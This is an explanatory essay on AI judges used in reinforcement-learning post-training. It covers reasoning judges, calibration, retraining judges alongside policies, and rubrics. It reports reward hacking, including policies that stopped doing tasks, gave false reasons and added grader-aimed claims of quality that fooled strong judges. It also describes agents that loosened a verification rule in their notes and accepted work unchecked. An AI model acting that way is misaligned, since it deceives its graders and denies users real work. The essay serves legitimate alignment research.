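A judge can also become more capable by doing more work on each answer, as a *reasoning* model does when it writes out intermediate steps before giving its verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, compared reasoning judges with judges that gave a score straight away.

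Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used one strong model in place of human labellers. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in the Scale AI study, scored a large set of answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each score (*distillation*), and were then trained further to score accurately. The researchers trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge.

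The judges that didn't reason all failed in the way Gao and colleagues had described. Most policies eventually got the top mark of 9 from their own judge while their score from the reference judge fell. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, as one would expect if it made exploitable answers rarer without eliminating them. For example, if the odds that a policy writes such an answer grow by 5% at every step, answers that start out ten times rarer become equally common after about 47 more steps.

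With the distilled reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge on answers generated before any policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. On this scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
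| 14 billion, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |
| 8 billion, brief reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Suffers most among the distilled judges |
| 8 billion, moderate reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below the best |
| 4 billion, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, long reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

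Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test barely predicted how well a judge worked in training, so a developer who relied on it would have chosen the wrong judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against it ended up hacking it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less than either 14-billion-parameter judge, but the reference judge rated the policies trained against it far higher.

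The policies' answers count against the argument from understanding, although the results so far seemed to show that careful reasoning had closed the loopholes. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Its answers gave false reasons for not doing the task and included claims, aimed at the grader, that the response was good. All of the more than 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. The reference judge's scores had risen slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then much faster, which the researchers take as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

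Answers were fooling the reference judge as well as the training judge, so part of the apparent improvement in score came from deception. Distillation probably explains why the two judges failed together. A judge trained to reason like GPT-OSS-120B is likely to share its weak points, so an answer that fools one will tend to fool the other. A judge not trained on that reasoning has different weak points, and GPT-OSS-120B can still detect answers that exploit them. Liu and colleagues showed that distillation mattered but didn't test this explanation directly.

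Rewriting the instructions didn't help. The grading prompt already contained rules against this kind of answer, because the researchers had seen similar ones in early trials. They added rules aimed at the specific pattern, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it after several attempts. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, the 8-billion-parameter policy beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, but only 39% of the time on the benchmark's harder prompts. The other two policies did worse on the benchmark, perhaps because they started from different models.

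Judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one gave the same result in a smaller test. The reasoning version agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the version without reasoning agreed on 90.0%. The policy trained with the reasoning version did about as well on Arena-Hard as o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, again largely by misleading the judge.

This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding a principle protects a judge from being exploited. GPT-OSS-120B could presumably explain why an answer that ignores the request is bad, but it failed to apply that principle to text that hundreds of updates had optimized for a high score.

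### A judge that knows how sure it is

Another proposal is to make the judge better calibrated. A judge is *calibrated* if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. A fixed judge can lose this property as the policy changes. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 100 summaries, of which 80 are useful and 20 are bare lists. If training makes the bare lists four times as common and changes nothing else, the judge gives 0.8 to 160 summaries, and only half of them are useful.

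Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration throughout training on the answers of the model being trained. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added component that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. Here the question was whether a maths solution is correct. They averaged these probabilities over different orders of the options and adjusted them using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models. They then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 100 steps. An otherwise identical run used the same underlying language model as an ordinary judge, with the score taken from the probabilities it gave to the option letters.

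The calibrated judge stayed accurate as the policy changed. Its calibration error, the average distance between its scores and the true rate of correct answers, was 0.074 over 25,600 answers, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, so on average it never gave the policy too much reward. The policy's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% reached by a policy trained with the correct answers. A policy trained on random rewards reached 72.8%, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the gain.

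But the ordinary judge wasn't hacked either. Its scores also stayed below the true accuracy, by 9 to 13 points, and its policy reached 75.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Calibration halved the error, but there was no sign of hacking for it to prevent. The run was also short, with a very small policy and a judge about 15 times its size. The training method, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, may also have helped prevent hacking.

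The judge did worse where the policy was weakest. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, but seemingly by less than one trained with the correct answers. The judge wrongly accepted 9 to 10% of incorrect answers throughout, with no rise that would suggest hacking. It was also overconfident in other subjects. Among answers it scored above 0.9 before calibration, 91% were right on a test of instruction following, but only 76% on graduate-level science and 74% on computer code. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the last two figures to the limited information available to the judge, since a model that reads code without running it can miss a fault that only a test would reveal.

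All these tasks have answer keys, and even the instruction-following test uses instructions that a program can check. Calibration needs this, because a probability of being right is meaningful only if someone can establish what is right. To calibrate a judge for "suitable for a busy reader", a developer would have to collect labels from people, and the judge's probabilities would then describe how likely those people are to approve.

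### Whether the policy catches up

A stronger judge clearly helps. In the Scale AI runs, it cut the exploitation rate in medicine to less than a third of the weak judge's and stopped it from rising. In the Meta and Yale runs, the peak came later and was higher with a larger judge without reasoning. The computing demands are considerable, since the reasoning judges needed as many graphics processors as the policies they were training, and comparing pairs of answers took about six times longer than scoring them one at a time.

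A policy can exploit a judge more capable than itself. An 8-billion-parameter model produced answers that fooled a 120-billion-parameter judge and GPT-4.1. The policy had hundreds of updates to learn which answers scored well, while a frozen judge doesn't learn from its mistakes. The policy learned mostly from a small judge trained to imitate the large one, a fairly accurate copy that took less compute to run.

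GPT-OSS-120B appears in both studies, and its results seem to conflict. When it was the training judge at Scale AI, exploitation did not grow. When it was the reference judge for Liu and colleagues, it gave high scores to answers that ignored the user. Training length may explain the difference, since the Scale AI runs ended at about step 475 and scores in the other study rose sharply only after step 700, though steps in the two set-ups aren't the same size. The form of grading may also matter. A rubric asks whether particular content is present, so an answer that avoids the task scores low, while a single score for overall quality leaves more room for persuasion. The Scale AI runs also used a small KL penalty, which the other study left out by default. Telling these explanations apart would require using GPT-OSS-120B as a rubric judge in a run two or three times longer, with and without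 the penalty, and reading the resulting answers.

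## When the judge is retrained along with the policy

Policy-side drift can lower a frozen judge's agreement with the people who set the standard, because the policy being trained changes the cases the judge sees. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" in a related setting, where a judge grades the output of a system in use and new users or new policies change the cases.

Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers can correct this. The judge's reading then moves toward the one reflected in the labels, so how the judge reads the principle depends on who supplies them.

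### Labels from a fixed outsider

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of their loop, described earlier among the formal accounts, with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. Each round used labels for 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

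Anyone who runs more than one round has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the options for the labelled pairs, the judges and the policy.

| What carries over | Options | Outcome with the small judges |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | Newest only; a sample of constant size from all rounds; all pairs so far | Pooling all pairs gave the highest gold scores |
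| Judges | Newest only; the mean or the lowest of all judges' scores; one judge with averaged weights | No combination clearly beat the newest judge alone |
| Policy's starting point | The original model; the last round's policy; a point between the last round's start and end | Restarting from the original model was the most robust |

The loop reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, however the researchers combined the pairs. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every configuration.

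Pooling probably helps in part because it gives the judge more data. The last judge learned from four rounds of pairs instead of one, and Gao and colleagues had found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. But a judge trained only on the newest pairs also did much better than the first-round judge, with no more data, so its advantage must come from the answers in those pairs. Those answers came from a policy that had already trained against a judge, so they include the kinds of answers an earlier judge overrated.

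The policy's starting point mattered because a better judge can't always repair a damaged policy. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers after so much training. Hardt's proofs exclude this situation, in which the policy writes only bare lists and a corrected judge has no explanations to reward.

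These experiments show that retraining can update a judge that has become outdated as its policy changed. They can't show the standard itself changing, because the labeller's preferences stayed fixed and the researchers defined quality as the labeller's score.

### A checker that settles only some cases

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) updated both the policy and the judge in a single training run on maths problems with known answers. The judge, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and gave a score between 0 and 1. At each step the policy wrote 16 solutions per problem, the judge scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. The judge then trained on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which pushed their scores further apart.

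The correct solutions came from the policy itself. A program called Math-Verify extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. On a benchmark of labelled solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, because it can't always find an answer in an unexpected format. Its acceptances are therefore much more reliable than its rejections, so Hong and colleagues used them to find correct examples. For each problem, they randomly picked one of the policy's accepted solutions. A copy of the original, untrained policy then rewrote it to end in a wrong answer, retrying until Math-Verify rejected the result. If this produced no valid pair, the judge skipped the problem.

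When the researchers froze the judge instead, its scores for the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose to nearly 1.0 around step 120. At the same point, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, dropped from 58% to below 52%. The paper's results table lists its accuracy as 29.7%, presumably at the end of the run, compared with 54.6% before training. With the updated judge, the average score stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. A second policy, Llama-3.2-1B, showed the same pattern.

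A policy rewarded by Math-Verify alone reached 57.55%, only half a point below the policy trained with the updated judge. The experiment is good evidence that updating the judge prevented the collapse, but weaker evidence that a developer who has a program like Math-Verify needs a judge at all.

It is also unclear how the updates prevented the collapse. Hong and colleagues think that the judge closes each loophole as the policy finds it. But the solutions that fooled the frozen judge would never have entered the training pairs as mistakes, because the incorrect examples were all rewritten versions of correct ones. The updates may have worked because the two solutions in a pair share a style and differ mainly in whether they are right, so the judge has to rely on correctness to tell them apart.

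The judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark would not have revealed any of this. It stayed near 89.7% throughout the run, while the frozen judge that the policy exploited had scored 89.4%. The updates must have mostly affected how the judge graded the kinds of answers the policy was writing, which the benchmark did not contain.

Agnihotri and Kapoor may not have trained for long enough to see the failure that occurred with Cooper's frozen judge. Their calibrated judge was also frozen and also graded maths. The gap between its grades and the truth stayed steady for 100 steps, and the policy's answers grew longer without earning more reward. Steps in the two set-ups aren't equivalent, but a run of 100 steps can't rule out a collapse at 120.

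Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a checking program, so it doesn't extend easily to tasks without clear criteria for correctness. *CAFE* (2026) uses the result of a task instead of a program. One model acts as both a search agent and the critic that advises it. Advice that preceded a successful search becomes the preferred example, and advice from a matched failure becomes the rejected one. When a judge applies a principle, a program that checks only part of that principle may be worse than no program. Suppose a developer writes a program that accepts a hospital summary if it names all four risks. Every bare list of the four names would pass. The updates would then teach the judge to prefer a bare list to a version with one name missing, as the naming judge does, and the program's precision would appear perfect.

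### Labels from the judge itself

In self-rewarding training, the model gets no outside labels after the seed examples. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge after each round on answers that people had written and ranked. They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge put two answers in the same order as the human ranking.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
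| Answers given 5 out of 5 that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of the model's own answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model's judging improved, but most of the improvement came before the two rounds of training without outside labels. Seed examples of grading, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds added three points. The second round added less than the first, on a test set of only 541 examples, and the share of top marks that matched the human favourite fell back slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging improved because the model was getting better at following instructions in general, and a grading prompt is an instruction. They expect the gains to level off in practice.

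The wording of that prompt mattered more than either round. Yuan and colleagues also tried another five-point scale that described the marks as levels of quality instead of points that add up. Before the model had seen any grading examples, its pairwise accuracy was 26.6% with this scale, compared with 65.1% with the cumulative scale.

These accuracy figures come from tests on answers written by people, not on the model-written answers that the judge had to grade in the loop. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and the top mark on the scale requires an answer "without extraneous information". The longer answers may really have been better, since human reviewers (the researchers themselves) also preferred the later models on 50 prompts, or the judge may have become more tolerant of padding. Having M1, M2 and M3 grade the same set of long and short answers would have helped to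 distinguish these explanations, but the published tests don't include this. Yuan and colleagues say they don't know whether reward hacking can happen in their loop.

The loop also never trains judging directly. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stays the same limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore has the model write answers, grade them, and then act as a "meta-judge" that assesses its own gradings. The model trains on preference pairs of better and worse gradings, as well as better and worse answers. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this brought the model's judgments closer to those of both people and GPT-4, with no additional human labels. However, answers grew so long that the method needed a separate technique to control their length, so better agreement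 with people on a test did not remove the judge's preference for long answers.

Lee and colleagues come closest to training a judge on written principles. In their data, GPT-4 had rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty. A judge trained on one overall preference agreed with GPT-4's labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training it to judge each principle separately raised this to 81.6%, and adding GPT-4's explanations raised it to 84.0%. The judge gives its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation can't guide that verdict, and the benefit must come from what the judge learned by training on explanations.

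They then ran several rounds in which the trained policy became the next round's judge, and found that its answers improved by less each time. It kept its ability to judge, in that it could still pick out the better of its own answers, as assessed by GPT-4. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figures, this tests the judge on the policy's own writing. But GPT-4 also supplied the labels that taught the model to judge. If GPT-4 reads "helpful" as "long and thorough", the model's judgments and the test would share that reading.

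Policies also tend to stop improving after a few rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), an AI-judge method brought a Llama-3-8B model's win rate to about 22% in the second round, but the rate fell below 20% in the third. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts every round may be the cause. It tested only the policy's answers, so a decline in judging is another possible cause.

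### When a judge prefers its own style

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than equally good ones by other models. Similar models can also overrate one another's answers, because they tend to score the same answers highly.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which self-preference is built into the reward. The score of an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, so the answers that the model is most likely to write get the highest scores. The ideal update under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e<sup>λ·score</sup>, and with this score it becomes

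$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\lambda\log\pi_t(y)}=\pi_t(y)^{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the model answers the hospital request with a bare list 60% of the time and with one particular explanation 40% of the time, and λ is 1. Bare lists rise to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If the model had started with 40% bare lists, they would have fallen to 4% after three rounds. In both cases, the loop amplifies whichever answer was more common at the start, regardless of the principle.

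A judge that follows a grading prompt isn't measuring probability, so it doesn't necessarily behave like this. Its self-preference could be harmless in training, because GRPO cancels any bonus that all of a policy's answers share. The bonus does harm when it varies within the group and is largest for the most typical answers. A self-preference test that compares a judge's marks for two different models wouldn't distinguish a shared bonus from one that varies within the group.

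Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues measured self-preference, but Lee and colleagues compared their usual judge, a frozen copy of the model, with a run in which the current policy judged its own answers as it trained. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions, was 42.4% when it judged itself and 44.9% with the frozen judge. The lower rate is what one would expect if the judge was starting to favour the policy's new habits, but a difference of 2.5 points on 805 questions could easily be chance.

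The best evidence on similar models is the study by Liu and colleagues described in the previous section, in which GPT-OSS-120B and judges distilled from it gave high marks to the same evasive answers. That experiment kept its judges frozen, so they shared this weakness from the start. The result still suggests that a model closely related to the training judge makes a poor reference judge for any loop.

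Length is an unreliable sign of self-preference. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) ran repeated rounds of DPO in which a separate reward model, apparently the same one each time, scored the answers. Without a length penalty, answers by the third round were about three times as long as GPT-4's and full of repetition. An unchanging judge that favors longer answers can by itself cause this growth, so the growth in Yuan and colleagues' answers doesn't show that their judge had changed.

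Readings co-adapt only if the policy's new answers change how the judge reads the principles, and that changed reading then changes what the policy writes next. Wolf et al. and Hong et al. show that a policy can change until an outdated judge no longer grades it well, and that outside labels can correct the judge. Readings could co-adapt in Yuan et al.'s training loop, but their tests couldn't detect it.

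In the training loop in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns from its own scores, which is the feature most likely to produce drift. The model scores the policy's answers, drops the unclear cases, and trains on the rest, using the answers it scored high as good examples and those it scored low as bad ones. In Hardt's terms, the labels contain no outside signal. A judge that gives bare lists slightly higher scores would put them among the good examples, and the update would widen the difference. Whether this happens in practice depends on how strongly the scores feed back, which would have to be measured on a judge with a known misreading.

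### The cost of one set of weights

When the policy and the judge are one model, training it to judge can change how it writes, even with perfect labels. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tested this in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote short programs. Unit tests determined which programs were correct. One version trained with GRPO on the test results alone. The other also trained on its own attempts, choosing the better of two programs and repairing programs that had failed.

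After five rounds, the second version had moved 34 times as far from the starting model as the first, measured by KL divergence, despite a stronger KL penalty. It solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a separate benchmark, while the first version solved 79.6%, the same as before training. In the sixth round, the second version passed 69.6% of its training tests, its highest rate so far, but its HumanEval score was still lower than before training.

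The judge's labels can't have caused the drift, because they came from running the code. But the evidence is thin, since the gap on HumanEval is about four problems out of 164 in a single run. Training also weighted repairing programs twenty times as heavily as comparing them, so most of the drift probably came from learning to repair. Batjargal and Tomuro did not measure how well the model judged, so their result concerns only the policy.

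Other studies disagree about whether training a model to judge makes it worse at following instructions. Yuan and colleagues found that adding grading examples made no difference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training the model to judge each principle separately lowered its win rate as a policy from 67.4% to 59.3%, and adding explanations raised it to 65.7%. They suspect the many extra comparison tasks, each with a one-letter answer, crowded out ordinary writing.

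### Why learning from outcomes favours acceptance

A judge can also change how it reads a rule without any change to its weights, by remembering how its earlier verdicts turned out. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, studied this in a game between two AI agents. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task and then check each other's work. A written rule lets them accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, and otherwise requires them to reject it. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the agents can send each other only about 1,000 characters per episode, so the only verdict the rule allows is rejection. After each verdict, the game reports whether it matched the truth about the other agent's work.

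Let *p* be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Without the log, the expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accept}]=10\,p\qquad\qquad\mathbb{E}[\text{reject}]=10\,(1-p)$$

In this game *p* is about 0.87, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule learns that it was "wrong" in 87% of episodes.

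Punishing harmful mistakes more heavily is an obvious fix, but it works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1, a wrong rejection −1, and a wrong acceptance −(1 + λ), where λ is the extra penalty. Then accepting without evidence earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns 1 − 2*p*. Accepting pays better whenever

$$\lambda<\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty has to exceed 11.4 at *p* = 0.87, 36 at *p* = 0.95, and 196 at *p* = 0.99. A policy's work is supposed to improve during training, and the better it gets, the less an outcome-based reward encourages anyone to check it.

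The agents behaved as the calculation predicts. Neither of two agents running the open model Qwen3.6-27B accepted work without the log in the first episode, but over ten episodes both did so 65% of the time. Each agent writes itself a private note between episodes, and the rule's meaning changes in these notes. After a rejection that the game marked wrong, one agent noted that it "should interpret this as needing sufficient evidence", and in the next episode it accepted. In an earlier set of games with the same model, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest task success of the ten models that had played the game, both agents accepted work without the log in 82% of episodes.

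This is the section's clearest case of a judge coming to read a written rule differently. The rule's wording and the model's weights stay the same, while the verdicts go from no unsupported acceptances to a majority of them. The two agents also reinforce each other's new reading, since each acceptance earns both of them points. The change is in the agents' memory, though, so clearing their notes would presumably undo it.

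Luo and colleagues argue that training on outcomes would put the same habit into the weights, but their comparisons don't include a model trained that way. They instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on whether the model has the complete log. If it does, a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If it doesn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, whether or not the work was correct. After twelve updates, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0% of episodes.

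The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong. They wrote a note loosening the rule after 32% of these reports, down from 78%, and after writing one, they accepted without the log in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. The training also worked when the researchers reworded the rule, so the model hadn't just memorised a phrase. But when Luo and colleagues rewarded the verdicts and messages but not the agents' own tasks, task success after four updates was 80.8%, five points below the untrained model's. This is further evidence that training one set of weights to judge can make the model worse at its other work.

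Any judge that learns from whether its pass or fail verdicts proved right can earn a high reward without checking the work when most of the work is good. Suppose a criterion says that a hospital summary must describe each risk accurately, which a judge can verify only by going back to the report. If 87% of the policy's summaries are accurate, a judge that passes every summary unread is right 87% of the time, so rewarding correct verdicts does little to train it to check the report. Cooper avoids this by training its judge on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. If the judge scores both alike, the loss pushes it to score the correct one higher.

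Luo and colleagues' remedy requires somebody to define what counts as evidence, and even in their game that definition involved interpretation. A program checked whether an agent had received the complete log by looking for an exact copy of the text. In a version of the game where the log could be sent, 36.4% of the trained agents' supposedly unsupported acceptances followed a complete log that the program did not recognise because its formatting characters were different. For "mention all the main risks", a developer would have to specify what a judge must find in the summary before giving credit, which is what the naming judge and the explaining judge already disagreed about.

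## Rubrics and checklists as a way to fix the reading

Developers usually use a rubric to specify what a judge must find. A judge that gives a whole answer one mark has to decide which qualities matter, how much of each is enough and how to weigh them against each other. A rubric settles most of this before training starts, so the judge can check the answer against one criterion at a time. Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call the smallest criteria atomic, because the judge decides "whether" an answer does something, not "how much". A careless mistake on one criterion changes the score only by that criterion's weight, whereas a careless overall verdict can reverse a preference.

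### Splitting the word "mention"

In the hospital example, the rubric gave 1.0 for each main risk the summary mentioned, and the two judges disagreed about what counted as a mention. The developer could split each of those four criteria into two, one for naming the risk and one for explaining what could go wrong. Both judges would then credit the bare list with four names and no explanations.

The developer still has to divide the 1.0 between the name and the explanation. The table shows the three summaries' scores under two ways of dividing it, with the rest of the rubric unchanged.

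| Answer | Naming 0.3, explaining 0.7 | Naming 0.7, explaining 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Partial explanation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Full explanation | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With the second division, training favors the bare list over the partial explanation, as it did under the naming judge. The two answers switch order when naming a risk is worth 0.575.

Splitting the criterion therefore closes the reading gap between the judges but not the wording gap. The developer's interpretation is now a number that a colleague can see and dispute, whereas the naming judge's interpretation only showed up in its verdicts. The new criterion also needs some interpretation. One judge might accept "records could go missing" as an explanation, while another might require the summary to say what that would mean for patients. The developer can keep splitting the criterion, but listing every sentence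 the summary needs would amount to writing the summary in the rubric.

### What rubric rewards have gained

Rubrics can improve a judge's accuracy even without training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on ten test sets in which the better answers were already known. It scored 64.9 on average without a rubric and 71.3 with one written by GPT-4.1 mini. Most of the gain came from two tests. The score rose from 13.2 to 42.5 on instructions with exact requirements, and from 63.4 to 79.6 on staying on topic. Scores on the other eight rose by about two points on average.

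The best-known training result comes from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They turned each instruction into a checklist, had a judge grade answers against it, and used the resulting preferences to train the policy with DPO. Xu and colleagues collected the published scores for policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on preferences from different sources.

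| Source of preferences | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| AI judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Rubric writer and judge trained together | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 42.5 |

IFEval contains requests with constraints that a program can check, and InfoBench has more open-ended instructions. The checklist policy beat the starting model and the Skywork policy on both, while the policy trained on the AI judge's preferences got slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues reran InfoBench, the checklist policy still beat the starting model, 81.5 to 76.0. But the Skywork policy did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which compare whole answers for general quality. The results therefore support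 the title's claim for instruction following but not for answers in general. InfoBench also grades an answer by checking separate requirements, which may favour a policy trained the same way.

The gains from *Rubrics as Rewards* look smaller outside medicine and science. In scores Xu and colleagues collected for a creative-writing benchmark, the rubric-trained policy scored 38.8, compared with 37.4 for its starting model.

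The size of the gain depends heavily on who writes the rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot requests in *Rubric Armor*. When a model wrote each rubric straight from the request, the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 18.2%, from 28.9% to 30.2%, and from 40.0% to 41.7%. With more carefully made rubrics, described below, the same policies reached 24.3%, 33.6% and 42.4%. The policy with the lowest initial win rate gained the most in both cases.

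### One general principle or many specific ones

A rubric is specific by design, but a constitution may not have to be. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried replacing the list of principles with a single one, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power, but more detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

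In the later study of 56 rules, described above, a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit was one of the two that five judges disagreed on most. This is compatible with the first result, since one judge can apply a vague principle consistently enough to train a policy even if the other four would apply it differently. But a developer who relies on a single general principle is choosing a particular judge's idea of what is best for humanity, and using a different judge could produce a different policy.

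Specific criteria help most when the request itself is specific, as the jump from 13.2 to 42.5 suggests. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. One answer discusses the violence of armed conflict, and the other explains that a thumb war is a harmless game. Of two other judges, one chose the answer about armed conflict and the other failed to decide. Xu and colleagues' rubric writer began with a "hard rule" that the answer must directly address thumb wars, and the judge then chose correctly. The rubric also had softer "principles", such as a respectful tone. Xu and colleagues chose the example to show their method at its best, but it illustrates a sensible approach, in which exact criteria cover what the user plainly asked for and general ones cover the rest.

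Someone also has to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got better results with a single overall mark, which suggests that specific wording and general judgment may work best together.

### What a rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric doesn't cover what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy they had trained under their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had the same three-model panel grade the policy's answers and the starting model's on 500 questions, once against the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities and then overall.

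Both versions of the panel picked a winner on 432 questions. The panel with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%), while the panel without it preferred the starting model on 355 (82%). They disagreed in this way on 304 questions. The paper's text gives slightly lower shares, 85.8% and 78.4%. The ratings without the rubric show where the answers got worse.

| Quality (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained policy |
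|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by whether they reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer (presence criteria), or leaving something out, such as an invented claim (absence criteria). Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. This imbalance is natural, because it's easier to list the facts a good answer needs than all the ways an answer can mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The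 average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The longer answers contained more false claims, but apparently not a higher proportion of false claims. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were wrong was no higher (−0.01). The hospital rubric also has no criterion that penalises false claims, so a 600-word summary that explains the four real risks and invents a fifth would score 0.88, the same as the full explanation without the invented risk.

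A stronger judge reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science under the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the panel had no rubric.

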